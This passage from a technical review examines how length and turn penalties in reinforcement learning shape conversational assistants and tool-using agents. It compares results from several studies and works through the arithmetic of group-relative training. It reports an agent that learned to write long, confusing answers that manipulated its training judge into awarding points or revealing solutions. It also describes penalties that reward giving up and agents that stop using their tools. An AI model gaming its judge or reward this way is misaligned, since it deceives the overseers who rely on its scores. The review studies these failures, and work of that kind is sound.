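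If the reward penalizes both turns and tokens, their weights set an exchange rate. At 0.05 per turn and 0.0005 per token, a turn is worth 100 tokens, so merging two exchanges raises the reward as long as it adds fewer than 100 tokens of text. In Zeng and colleagues' writing task, one fewer user message is worth about 190 tokens of visible assistant text, or about 1,670 tokens (well over a thousand words) of the user's own typing. The reward would favor sending one questionnaire that takes the user an hour to fill in rather than asking two quick questions in separate messages. In mathematics, a saved turn is worth more than the entire typing penalty, however much the user writes.

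Zeng and colleagues' results show no sign of such questionnaires. The simulated users' replies in the writing task averaged about 22 tokens. But these users tended to answer briefly no matter what the assistant asked, so the assistant had little chance to learn in training how little their long answers would add to the penalty.

*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an extra turn can save text. Two players each see one picture and have to decide whether the first contains more beads than the second. If the first player asks how many beads there are, the other can answer "three". If the first player didn't ask, the second would have to describe the picture without knowing which detail mattered.

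Their benchmark measures how well language models exploit this possibility. Two copies of a model play a game in which each has information the other needs. Each player may write a total of 128 tokens, and Eisenstein and colleagues vary the number of turns. With two turns, each player sends one message of up to 128 tokens, and with sixteen, each sends up to eight messages of 16 tokens. Hidden reasoning doesn't count towards the limit. Since players could always send a long message in pieces, more turns should never make a competent pair worse, and they should help when the answer to one question affects what to ask next.

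Eisenstein and colleagues tested five models on five games, with 1,000 examples of each game. In three of the games, the players must work out which of two positions came earlier in a chess game, answer a question about two images, or find the one person who appears in both of their databases. In the other two, one player describes a picture and the other picks it out from several photographs or geometric shapes.

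More turns mostly didn't help. On questions about two images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with hidden reasoning fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen. Without hidden reasoning, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%, so asking questions may partly replace hidden reasoning. Results in the database game improved considerably with more turns, but largely because the models guessed one person per turn. With sixteen turns, a simple program that guessed people at random did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with hidden reasoning.

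In the two picture-selection games, every model became less accurate as the number of available turns grew, mainly because the models committed to an answer too early. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had sixteen turns to identify a photograph, it used fewer than four on average, although the instructions encouraged it to ask when in doubt. As a result, the players wrote less text in total when they had more turns available. Under a token penalty, these less accurate dialogues would have scored as more efficient.

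Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether the very short messages were the problem, since 16 tokens leave little room for a description. They kept the number of tokens per turn constant, so that additional turns gave the players more text overall. For the Gemini Flash models they tested this way, accuracy still didn't improve consistently in the games with images. The models already tended to stop early, although none of these tests penalized length or rewarded stopping. A turn penalty in later training would reinforce that tendency.

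In a similar photograph game played by voice, people identified the right picture in 86 to 91% of cases. Together they used about 60 words per dialogue, over an average of 5.5 turns. The comparison with the models is rough, because the people had about twice as many distracting pictures (twelve), always had a correct answer available, and could talk for as long as they wanted within a five-minute session. Even so, they were more accurate than the models and took more turns than Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it was allowed sixteen, so a flat penalty per turn would have lowered their score more than the model's.

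## What length penalties cost in task success

To measure how a length penalty affects task success, one has to train the same assistant with and without it and compare the two versions. Zeng and colleagues did this for their effort penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve hard competition math problems, write Python functions whose requirements the user had only partly stated, and write articles that matched one the simulated user had in mind.

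They also varied how the assistant was trained to predict the user's reply. All four versions they compared had the same instructions to predict the reply privately and use the prediction to revise a draft before showing it. Only two received extra training in these predictions, based on what the simulated user actually replied.

Each cell below gives the task score out of 100, then the assistant's visible turns and tokens per conversation. The score is the percentage of problems solved in mathematics, the percentage of tests the program passes in coding, and the overlap in wording with the target article in writing.

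| Prediction training | Effort penalty | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 79.6 / 1.78 / 541 | 51.1 / 3.57 / 460 | 19.1 / 4.89 / 960 |
| Yes | No | 82.2 / 1.71 / 871 | 54.4 / 3.98 / 527 | 19.2 / 6.00 / 1,396 |
| No | Yes | 77.8 / 1.66 / 290 | 47.0 / 3.78 / 571 | 18.0 / 5.69 / 1,198 |
| No | No | 77.2 / 1.73 / 581 | 48.1 / 4.29 / 550 | 18.1 / 5.79 / 1,168 |

With prediction training, the version with the length penalty scored lower on all three tasks, by 2.5 points in mathematics, 3.4 in coding and 0.1 in writing. The version without the penalty showed the user 61% more text in mathematics, 15% more in coding and 45% more in writing, where every conversation ran to the six-turn limit.

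The differences in score could easily be chance. The standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of tasks, is about 1.6 points for each of the two mathematics scores and over 3 points for each coding score. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 2.3 points for the 2.5-point difference in mathematics and about 4.4 for the 3.4-point difference in coding. Both versions worked on the same test tasks, so comparing them task by task might give a clearer answer, but Zeng and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also used a single random seed in training, and the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

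Without prediction training, the penalty made even less difference. With the penalty, the score was 0.6 points higher in mathematics, 1.1 points lower in coding and almost the same in writing. Scores were lower with the penalty in five of the six comparisons, but none of those five differences is convincing alone.

The size of the penalty makes the results harder to interpret. With prediction training, shorter conversations reduced the penalty by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points per task on the same 100-point scale. This roughly offsets the 0.1-point loss in writing, but the losses of 2.5 or 3.4 points in mathematics and coding would lower the total reward. If those losses are real, the reward didn't favor them, so the penalty must have led training to a worse result in some other way. One possibility is group-relative training, which can magnify small differences in reward.

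### Fewer words or fewer turns

In mathematics, the penalty reduced visible text by 38% with prediction training and by 50% without it. These reductions are about six and seven times their standard errors, respectively. The number of turns rose slightly in one case and fell slightly in the other, but both changes could be due to chance.

The rules of the task probably explain this. A mathematics conversation ends once the assistant shows a correct answer, so the main way to save a turn is to be right sooner. The assistant can also end the conversation by submitting its last draft, but then it can't correct a wrong answer. Words are easier to cut because the score depends only on the final answer, so a shorter derivation scores just as well. A student trying to follow the reasoning might have wanted the half of the text that was cut, but the score doesn't measure that.

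In coding without prediction training, the penalty cut turns but not words. The average fell from 4.29 turns to 3.78, while visible text rose from 550 tokens to 571, so each turn became about 18% longer. This trade lowers the total penalty because, in the coding task, one fewer user message offsets about 125 tokens of assistant text. Saving half a message therefore offset about 60 tokens, and the assistant added only 21.

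The reduction in turns is nearly five times its standard error, but the increase in text is only half its standard error, so it is safer to say that the text didn't shrink than that it grew. The result also comes from only one of the three tasks, with one training run per version. When the assistant had prediction training, the penalty reduced both turns and words in coding. The result shows how an assistant might respond to the penalty, but it is weak evidence that assistants generally respond this way.

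The writing results depended even more on prediction training. Without it, the penalty hardly changed anything, and conversations still took 5.69 of the 6 possible turns. When the assistant had been trained to predict, the penalty cut conversations from 6.00 turns to 4.89 and reduced their text by 31%. An assistant that can't foresee objections may have no good way to tell when a draft is ready to submit, so a small penalty for continuing doesn't help it stop at the right point.

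### Collapsed interaction

Two simpler baselines had even shorter conversations in coding and writing. One was the untrained model with a brief prompt. The other had the same prompt and group-relative training on the full reward, including the effort penalty. Neither used the cycle of drafting, predicting and revising. In the writing task, both wrote a single article and then ended the conversation. In coding, they averaged 1.65 and 2.01 turns.

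Zeng and colleagues call this collapsed interaction and don't count it as efficiency, because the assistants in coding and writing never used the user's feedback. In coding conversations where the first program failed at least one test, the untrained model's average score stayed at 20.9 and the simply trained model's at 30.0, since neither revised its program. The version with both prediction training and the penalty had longer conversations because it was fixing its program, and its average score reached 38.4 after one more turn and 46.2 by the end.

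The untrained model already had short conversations, so the penalty may not explain why the trained baseline's were short. In mathematics, training with the penalty increased the average from 1.23 turns to 2.16 and from 1,104 tokens to 2,255. Zeng and colleagues didn't train this baseline without the penalty, so we don't know how long its conversations would otherwise have been. With the same reward, conversations on writing tasks averaged 5.69 turns when the assistant had the longer instructions and the drafting cycle but no prediction training.

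What the model tries during training may matter more here. Group-relative training can only compare the conversations it samples. If a model always submits its first article, the group won't include any longer conversations that might turn out better, so training can't learn to prefer them. Removing the penalty wouldn't add them to the group. The penalty could still help sustain the habit by lowering the reward for an occasional longer attempt that did no better.

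The trained baseline's final scores were better than the word "collapsed" suggests. In writing, it scored 17.9 with one turn and 353 tokens, while the version with the drafting cycle and penalty but no prediction training scored 18.0 with 5.69 turns and 1,198 tokens. In coding, the baseline scored 48.9 and the other version scored 47.0. By these measures, most of the additional conversation didn't improve the results until the assistant also learned to predict the user. However, the writing score measures overlap in wording, which is a crude way to judge an article, and a user might well have preferred the version they had a chance to correct.

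### Raising the charge for involving the user

Zeng and colleagues compared one penalty weight with no penalty. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, compared three weights. They subtracted the weight w from the reward for each action that involved the user.

They describe the results as a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the highest success rate the agent can reach for each amount of user involvement. A designer who changes the penalty weight hopes to choose a better point on this curve. An agent that gets better at using what it learns can move the whole curve upwards, so that it succeeds more often with the same involvement.

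None of the three penalty weights improved the trade-off between user involvement and task success. Heavier penalties could reduce user involvement, but they could also lower task success by discouraging the agent from exploring. Yao and colleagues think the reward gave the agent too little guidance. It reflected that the agent had involved the user six times, for instance, but not which of the six had been useless or what to do instead. Another weight might work better, and the finding comes from small models in a few puzzle-like tasks.

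The tasks come from UserRL, and each allows at most 12 or 15 turns. In the first, the agent tries inputs to an unknown formula and then has to work out its value for a new input. In the second, it has to identify a hidden person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. In the third, it reads a strange short story and has to discover the twist that explains it. In one story, for example, a man is highly respected for cleaning up piles of excrement at his company. The twist is that he is a programmer and the excrement is bad old code.

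The agent counts as involving the user only when it submits an answer for checking. Its questions about the hidden thing or the story don't count, although a language model playing the other party answers them. In an ordinary conversation, a real person would have to answer those questions too. The experiment therefore measures how often the agent asks someone to check a guess, which is much narrower than the length of the conversation.

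After the weights failed, Yao and colleagues set w to zero and had GPT-4o write example conversations in which an agent keeps track of what it has learned, abandons a theory when the evidence goes against it, and plans its questions around the number of turns left. They trained their agent to imitate these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

They also penalized two habits. The agent loses 0.002 points when it submits two answers in a row without gathering information in between. If it fails the task before using all its turns, it loses 0.01 points for each unused turn. This second penalty is nearly the opposite of a length penalty, and is meant to stop the agent from using up its token allowance on private reasoning before it has investigated enough.

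The table below shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. Each cell gives the score out of 100, followed by the percentage of actions that involved the user. The first row shows an agent trained with the original UserRL method.

| Training | Formula | Hidden thing | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 52.6 / 37.6% | 65.9 / 42.5% | 5.9 / 76.2% |
| Example habits and penalties | 69.2 / 21.5% | 65.9 / 18.7% | 11.3 / 29.2% |
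| Example habits only | 71.8 / 37.6% | 56.1 / 52.9% | 8.1 / 87.0% |
| Penalties only | 47.4 / 24.8% | 56.1 / 14.5% | 11.5 / 33.6% |

With both parts of the method, the agent scored at least as high as the UserRL agent on every task and involved the user far less. On the formula task, its trade-off curve was higher throughout. With one answer allowed, UserRL succeeded in 24.4% of cases and the new method in 26.9%. With two answers, the rates were 41.0% and 53.5%.

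The penalties accounted for most of the reduction in user involvement. When Yao and colleagues removed them but kept the example habits, the agent went back to guessing and waiting for a verdict. In the story task, 87% of its actions were submitted answers. Removing the penalties also lowered the agent's score on two of the three tasks, presumably because guesses took up turns it could have used to ask questions. On the formula task, where each guess gets a reliable verdict, the agent scored slightly higher without the penalties.

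Results were less favorable for an even smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters. The penalties again cut involvement on every task but raised the score on only one of the three.

A model could involve the user little and still score poorly. Among the commercial models on the formula task, Gemini 3 Flash submitted answers in 4.4% of its actions and scored 42.3, while GPT-5 submitted answers in 13.7% and scored 74.4. Allowing a second answer hardly helped Gemini but raised GPT-5's success rate from 50% to 69%.

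The percentages can also make an agent look less demanding than it is. An agent that submits three answers in six actions scores 50%, while one that submits three in fifteen scores 20%, even though the user still checks three answers and the conversation is longer. Yao and colleagues' agent gathered more information per answer than the UserRL agent, so part of its lower percentage may come from additional questions. A flat turn penalty would have applied to those questions too.

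The judges in the experiment were also open to manipulation. In the story task, Qwen3-8B scored the answers during training and GPT-4o scored them in the final test. The UserRL agent learned to write long, confusing answers that led Qwen3-8B to award points or reveal parts of the solution. It kept only about 15% of its training reward in the test, compared with 57.5% for the new method. Counting submitted answers would not have revealed this problem.

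### Higher scores with fewer tokens

Wu and colleagues had better results with a reward that included a token penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in four ways and compared each result with the original model, with and without a prompt that encouraged clarifying questions. All four trained versions scored higher than the prompted model in document writing, coding and mathematics, and wrote less in every case but one.

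Wu and colleagues' most interactive version solved 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and produced 2,370 tokens of text per conversation instead of 2,900. In coding, it passed 13.0% of tests instead of 11.0% and produced 1,310 tokens instead of 1,510. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% across their three tasks. The absolute gains are modest, amounting to 8 of 200 problems in mathematics, and they give no standard errors.

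Wu and colleagues never removed the penalty alone, so their results don't show how much it contributed. In document writing, they tested a reward that counted only the quality of the document, which removed the penalty, the interactivity score and the simulation of future turns all at once. They also tested the full reward without simulating future turns, and it did worse than the versions that simulated them. This supports their explanation that looking ahead made the difference.

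Training a model to look ahead could reduce the total text in a conversation even without a length penalty. In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The user objects, and the corrected program still fails. The trained model first asks which method to use and how to handle errors. Its program passes every test, and the conversation contains less text. Here, a reward based only on the final program would favor asking first, as long as the simulation continued far enough to include that program.

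The token penalty didn't prevent unnecessary questions on a new kind of task either. Wu and colleagues gave their coding-trained model questions about short stories, some of which were ambiguous. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%. The training seems to have made the model more likely to ask for clarification in general, and only partly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

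In a test with real users, Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. People using the trained assistant took 10.4% less time than those using the original model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one. They were also more satisfied, and their ratings of it rose as the conversation went on, while ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns.

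This is better evidence than simulated users can give, since the penalty is meant to protect people's time. But every participant had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant before finishing. An assistant that produced a good document after three exchanges still had to continue for another five, as did one that tended to give up after three. The study therefore shows that people got through a required conversation faster, but not whether the assistant would have ended an ordinary one too early or too late.

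Participants' comments suggest that some exchanges were still unnecessary. One participant praised the trained assistant for raising things they had never thought of, but another complained that it asked for information they had already given. A token penalty slightly lowers the reward for repeating a question, but a model that has lost track of the conversation may not detect the repetition.

### When success and brevity rise together

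An assistant can improve both success and efficiency by getting better at avoiding unnecessary work. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, adding prediction training while keeping the penalty raised the score by 1.8 points in mathematics, 4.1 in coding and 1.1 in writing. Users also sent 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing, because the assistant had already fixed some problems privately.

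These gains in score are again no larger than about one and a half standard errors. But prediction training also raised the score on every task without a penalty, so scores rose in all six comparisons. The reply counts are harder to interpret because they include only conversations in which the user replied at least once. The gains did not always come with shorter text. In mathematics, visible text nearly doubled from 290 tokens to 541, perhaps because the penalty had cut too much from the version that couldn't predict objections.

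Penalties are more likely to make an agent efficient at the expense of task success if it hasn't learned better habits. When Yao and colleagues used penalties without example habits, their agent involved the user much less than the UserRL agent did, but its score fell from 52.6 to 47.4 on the formula task and from 65.9 to 56.1 on the hidden-thing task. It improved only on the story task, where the UserRL agent had wasted most of its turns on guesses.

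Even the agent with better habits faced a trade-off when the penalty grew. When Yao and colleagues raised the penalty for consecutive answers from 0.0005 to 0.005 on the formula task, user involvement fell from 24.2% to 20.6%, but the score also fell, from 73.1 to 66.7. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 78 puzzles, so the loss would be about five puzzles, too few to be sure the drop is real. A drop is still to be expected, because a small penalty can discourage guesses that would have taught the agent nothing, but a larger one also discourages some that would have been right.

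Efficiency can also come at the expense of something the task score does not measure. *CollabBench* (2026) trains agents to work with other players on a shared task. When it removed the reward for responding to the other players' feelings, the agents finished in the fewest steps, but the quality of their collaboration collapsed and they became what the paper calls "silent executors". The experiment did not add a length penalty, but a designer who looked only at the number of steps would have chosen those agents.

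## How a penalty can reward giving up, and designs meant to prevent it

When two conversations both fail, a length penalty gives the shorter one the higher reward. Training then reinforces whatever made that conversation short, which may have been a choice to stop trying, even though the higher reward seems fair because the user lost less time. With the penalty weight of 0.01 that Zeng and colleagues used, the difference in reward is tiny, but group-relative training can still turn it into a strong incentive to stop.

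### Four failures and a tiny penalty

Suppose an assistant fails the same task four times, with effort scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each attempt gets a task score of 0, so the rewards differ only by the penalty. The table uses the published group-relative formula with the sample standard deviation.

| Effort | Reward at weight 0.01 | Advantage | Reward at weight 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
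| 0.2 | −0.002 | +1.16 | −0.2 | +1.16 |
| 0.4 | −0.004 | +0.39 | −0.4 | +0.39 |
| 0.6 | −0.006 | −0.39 | −0.6 | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | −0.008 | −1.16 | −0.8 | −1.16 |

At a weight of 0.01, the quickest failure scores only 0.003 above the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.0026 gives it an advantage of +1.16. At a weight of 1, the score difference and the standard deviation are both a hundred times larger, so the advantage is the same. Training therefore encourages the quickest failure more strongly than it would encourage a success in a group of two successes and two failures, where the advantage is +0.87.

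Suppose the two longer conversations had succeeded. At a weight of 0.01, their advantages would be +0.868 and +0.864, and those of the failures would be −0.864 and −0.868. The penalty changes each figure by only about 0.002.

The contrast comes from the size of the standard deviation used as the divisor. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates it for rewards that are either 0 or 1. With one success in a group of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples every difference. With four successes it is 0.5, so differences double. In the group of four failures, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies differences by almost 390.

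Zeng and colleagues' formula adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the largest advantage in the table only from 1.16 to 1.12.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for groups in which every answer is correct. They train models to solve mathematics problems with less redundant reasoning, and point out that a designer can't use the penalty weight to control how strongly brevity is preferred in such groups. The algebra is the same when every answer is wrong and the penalty applies to wrong answers too.

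Training can push towards giving up even when the reward favours going on. Suppose two conversations in each group of four stop at an effort of 0.2 and always fail, while the other two go on to an effort of 0.8 and each have a 5% chance of success. Going on is worth 0.05 − 0.008 = 0.042 on average and stopping is worth −0.002, so the reward itself creates no incentive to cut the conversation short.

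But about 90% of these groups contain no success, and in those the short conversations get an advantage of +0.87 and the long ones −0.87. The long conversations do better in the remaining groups, but there are too few of those to make up the difference, so the short conversations average +0.73 over all groups. Training favours the long conversations only when their chance of success exceeds about 37%, although the reward favours them from 0.6% upwards. Without the division, training would also favour them from 0.6%.

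All these figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. Real groups don't split so neatly, and the algorithm limits how far each update can move the model, so the calculation is a better guide to which way training pushes the model than to how far.

### Evidence for and against the calculation

Zeng and colleagues' results partly fit this. In mathematics, their tiny penalty cut the visible text by more than a third. But their assistant solved most of the problems, so most ties were probably between successes, where the shorter conversation is what a designer would want. In coding and writing, the task score can take many values, so exact ties are less likely, and a difference of 0.01 in the score outweighs the whole penalty. The assistant also couldn't end a conversation before showing the user a draft, so it could never learn to stop without trying.

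More direct evidence comes from single replies. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, subtracted a length penalty from the reward for correct answers and tried several weights. At every weight, the replies quickly became shorter and the task reward worsened. Their explanation, similar to the one in the table, is that a subtracted penalty lets the model raise its reward by being brief, whether or not it succeeds at the task.

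Li and colleagues also tried the length term used for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025. Under this rule, a wrong answer gets no penalty if its length is in the lower half of the group's range, and above that the penalty grows with length. Training collapsed, which they attribute to the length term not depending on success. They left out the results and don't say whether the model had learned to give up or failed in some other way.

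Other results suggest that the calculation matters less in practice. Chang and colleagues trained a small model with the usual group-relative method and two penalty weights, 0.0002 and 0.0005 per redundant token. With the lower weight, accuracy improved by 4.0% more and length fell by 4.4% less. The two weights should have given the same results if the weight cancelled in every group. The difference is consistent with the derivation, because the weight does count in groups that mix right and wrong answers. Such groups must have been common enough to affect the results.

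*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) removed both the division by the standard deviation and an adjustment for the length of each reply when training a model with one billion parameters. Two training runs reached 52.9% and 54.4% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The gap is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method, so the division made little difference to average accuracy. However, an average over mostly easy problems could hide a change on the few that the model almost always gets wrong.

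### Whose conversations end first

Most groups without a success come from hard problems. If an assistant has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain only failures, compared with 0.4% if it has a 50% chance. Sampling more conversations per task makes such groups less common, since at a 5% chance 81% of groups of four would contain only failures, but it also makes training more expensive.

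A per-turn penalty takes more reward away from slow problems, even when the assistant can solve them. At the old rate, each turn deducts a twentieth of the reward for a success, so a solution that takes four turns loses a fifth of its value and one that takes twenty turns loses all of it. Vague requests take longer because the first few turns only establish what the user wants. Someone who knows the name of the broken part and the error code gets to the solution sooner than someone who can only say that the machine makes a funny noise. The penalty therefore leaves less reward for helping the second person, who probably needs the help more.

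In Li and colleagues' tests, a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens lowered a model's score on difficult competition problems from 41.0% to 32.5%, but on an easier set only from 87.2% to 86.5%. A designer who looked only at the easier set would have seen little harm from the limit.

### Changing the comparison

Some remedies leave the reward alone and change how training compares the conversations. One is to stop dividing by the standard deviation when computing the advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three related algorithms and finds that only GRPO, the standard one, includes this division. Without it, the four failures in the table would have advantages between +0.003 and −0.003. The quickest failure would still have the highest advantage, but only by as much as the designer intended. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy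 Optimization* (2026), which reviews several such changes, removing the division makes training noisier.

Another remedy is to skip groups whose results are all alike. Chang and colleagues did this with DAPO, an algorithm that learns only from groups containing both right and wrong answers. The assistant then can't learn to give up from a task it always fails, but the hardest problems also drop out of training. In 50 training steps, DAPO reached the accuracy that the standard method took 250 steps to reach. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a separate deduction for overlong answers, so their comparison doesn't show how much the skipping helped.

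A third approach, called NGRPO, adds an imaginary conversation with the maximum reward to the group. When that reward is 1, the four failures all have advantages between −0.44 and −0.45. Training therefore discourages them almost equally, and the shortest failure gains almost nothing from its brevity. But the imaginary success contains no moves to imitate, so the assistant learns only that these four attempts were bad.

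Yao and colleagues go further and deduct reward for every unused turn in a failed task, which reverses the order. By the same arithmetic, if all four conversations fail and nothing else separates them, the longest one gets the highest advantage, so training encourages the assistant to drag out tasks it can't do.

### Multiplying success by efficiency

Instead of subtracting a penalty, Li and colleagues multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

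reward = task reward × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 · length ÷ average length in the group)

A correct answer keeps 75% of its reward at average length, 86% at half that length, and 60% at twice that length. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so in a group of wrong answers, the shorter ones no longer score higher. The method also works for partial success, because length affects the score less when the task reward is low.

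Multiplying the reward by a length penalty doesn't solve the problem of groups in which every answer is right. Length alone still determines how those answers rank, so a careful answer can be discouraged for being longer than the others. Li and colleagues skip such groups. They also set the penalty's strength to 0.33 after a short trial at the start of training, in which they looked for the strongest penalty that almost never gives a negative advantage to an answer with top marks and average length. When they set it to 1 instead, replies became much shorter and the model improved little over its starting point, so the penalty's strength still matters when it is multiplied.

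With these precautions, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 60.1% on one of the competition sets using 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after ordinary training. In open-ended chat, where a reward model scored the replies, ordinary training doubled the average reply length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Training with the length factor kept it at 1,178 and led to a slightly higher benchmark score than ordinary training.

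### A budget for each task

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, apply multiplication to tool calls. They train agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. No user takes part after the first question, so the experiments concern effort in general and not dialogue. Their reward is

reward = value × efficiency

value = 1 for a right answer, or b × share of the needed evidence found for a wrong one

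efficiency = 1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ · (1 − u))

u = calls ÷ budget + share of the needed evidence not found

Tanh ranges from −1 to 1, so the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The number γ sets how steeply the factor changes with the number of calls. A call that exactly repeats an earlier one counts twice. Suppose the budget is four calls, γ is 1, and the agent finds all the evidence and answers correctly. It earns 1.23 with two calls, 1.00 with four and 0.62 with eight. A wrong answer always earns less than a right one, because b is at most 0.30, which limits a wrong answer to 0.45, while a right answer earns at least 0.5 however many calls the agent makes. A wrong answer without any calls earns nothing.

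Before training, a judge model looks at a successful attempt at each task and removes the steps that weren't needed. After a second check that the number of remaining steps is realistic, that number becomes the task's budget. The 300 training tasks had budgets of three to five calls, although the original attempts had taken seven to twelve. The budget stays fixed, so the standard doesn't become stricter as the agent gets faster.

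The penalty can still reward giving up when two wrong answers rest on the same partial evidence, because the one with fewer calls scores higher. In a group of such failures, the division would magnify that difference too. Ye and colleagues therefore add the original successful attempt to every group. If all eight of the agent's own attempts earn zero, the added success gets an advantage of about +2.67 and each failure about −0.33. Because of the division, these figures are the same however poorly the added attempt scores for efficiency, so the magnification discourages giving up in this case.

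### The collapse to no calls

Ye and colleagues compared their method with their own reimplementation of OTC-PO, an earlier method. OTC-PO measures each attempt against the correct attempt in its group that used the fewest calls, so the standard becomes stricter as the agent learns to use fewer calls.

With a 27-billion-parameter model, the OTC-PO agent almost stopped using its tools, falling to an average of 0.01 calls per attempt after 300 training steps. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, it made no calls by the end, and its success rate in training fell too. The agent trained with CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls per attempt in the longer run, and fewer than 1% of its attempts used none.

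OTC-PO didn't collapse in this way with the two smaller models, possibly because a larger model can answer more questions from memory, which would make a correct answer without calls a more common standard for the rest of the group. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation. They also never removed the fixed budget or the added success separately, so it isn't clear which prevented the collapse. When they removed the penalty for missing evidence in the model with 9 billion parameters, success stayed almost the same and the average number of calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00, but OTC-PO hadn't collapsed at that size either.

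Before the collapse, the OTC-PO agent looked better than the untrained model, answering slightly more questions with about half as many calls. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of right answers and the average number of calls on 165 questions from GAIA, a test of long tasks that need tools. For OTC-PO at 27 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues tested a version saved before the collapse.

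| Agent | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5 / 8.27 | 40.2 / 8.26 | 51.3 / 10.66 |
| OTC-PO | 28.1 / 4.14 | 40.6 / 5.01 | 52.1 / 5.57 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9 / 5.01 | 39.8 / 3.42 | 57.4 / 5.20 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9 / 7.60 | 43.8 / 4.44 | 54.7 / 6.12 |

The user chooses between two settings of the same trained model, "low" and "high", with a tag in the prompt. During training, a call near the budget lowered the efficiency factor 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high tag. Only the middle-sized model answered more questions correctly on the high setting than on the low one. The largest gain was 6.1 points, or ten questions.

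Some of the saving came from giving up on hopeless attempts, which is what a length penalty should achieve. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model reached its limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of attempts and nearly always answered wrongly when it did. At the low setting, the agent reached the limit in 1.4% of attempts. But it also cut some useful calls: a judge model classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as adding nothing new, and 21% as necessary.

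The number of calls fell most on difficult questions. The agent at the low setting still made more calls on harder questions, but only 0.22 more for each additional call the untrained 9-billion-parameter model made. Making fewer calls didn't noticeably reduce its success on GAIA, but it did on simpler questions from other sources, most of which need two pieces of information. On one of these sets, the success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the low setting and to 70.4% at the high one. At this model size, both settings did worse than the untrained model on all four sets.

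To use the same reward for conversations, a designer would need a successful conversation for each training task and an automatic way to recognise success. The budget would also have to depend on the user. An expert and a beginner may ask an assistant about the same fault, and the expert may need three exchanges where the beginner needs ten. A budget fixed per task would penalise the beginner's conversation for being longer.

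### Charging length only when the task succeeds

A simpler design subtracts the length penalty from successful conversations and gives every failure zero. If success is all or nothing, this is equivalent to multiplying the success score by a length factor. Chang and colleagues use this design, partly to avoid giving the model a reason not to finish its answers. In their set-up, an answer cut off by the token limit scores zero. If finished wrong answers lost points for length, they would score below zero, and the model could improve its reward by never finishing. Similarly, an assistant in a conversation with a turn limit could learn to keep talking until the turns ran out.

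This design ignores length in failed conversations, so the assistant gains nothing by failing quickly. But the assistant also has no reason to admit that it can't help. An assistant that fails after fifty turns scores the same as one that fails after two, even though the first has used up an hour of the user's time.

The design can also lower scores on easy tasks. Li and colleagues tested a version by Arora and Zanette that reduces the reward for a correct answer when it is long compared with the other correct answers, and does not change the reward for wrong answers. On the easier mathematics set, ordinary training gave a score of 87.2% with 5,788 tokens per answer. A penalty weight of 0.01 gave 76.0% with 1,349 tokens, and a weight of 0.2 gave 60.5% with 1,265 tokens. On the difficult competition problems, the score stayed at about 41% in all three cases.

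So ranking every success above every failure isn't enough. Even at a weight of 0.2, a correct answer kept at least 80% of its reward, yet accuracy fell by more than a quarter of the points available. The arithmetic for uniform groups suggests that accuracy fell on the easy problems because they produce many groups in which every answer is right and only length counts. It would also explain why a weight twenty times larger shortened the answers by only another 6%, though not why it reduced accuracy so much more.

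Chang and colleagues tested a released model that was apparently trained with the same method, and its accuracy fell much less. It scored 81.8% on the easier set, compared with 85.1% for the model it was based on. The collapse in accuracy in the other comparison may therefore be due as much to the training settings as to the design.

Chang and colleagues' own penalty is narrower, applying only to text written after the model has settled on an answer. They chose it because they found that reasoning models usually reach an answer, keep it, and then check it repeatedly. In one small model, this checking made up about 40% of the reasoning, and the first complete answer was the final one in 96% of cases. The two models they trained with the penalty wrote 53% and 57% less than the originals and were 16% and 12% more accurate in relative terms. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the test's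 limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The small original model often ran out of tokens, and 23% of its unfinished attempts already contained the right answer.

A conversational version would penalize only the turns after the user has what they came for, without penalizing the questions that help them get it. That point is harder to identify in a conversation than in a mathematical solution, where one can check whether the answer changes after it first appears. A user who has a finished itinerary may mention in the next message that their father uses a wheelchair, and the itinerary may then need to change.

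### Adjusting the weight to meet a limit
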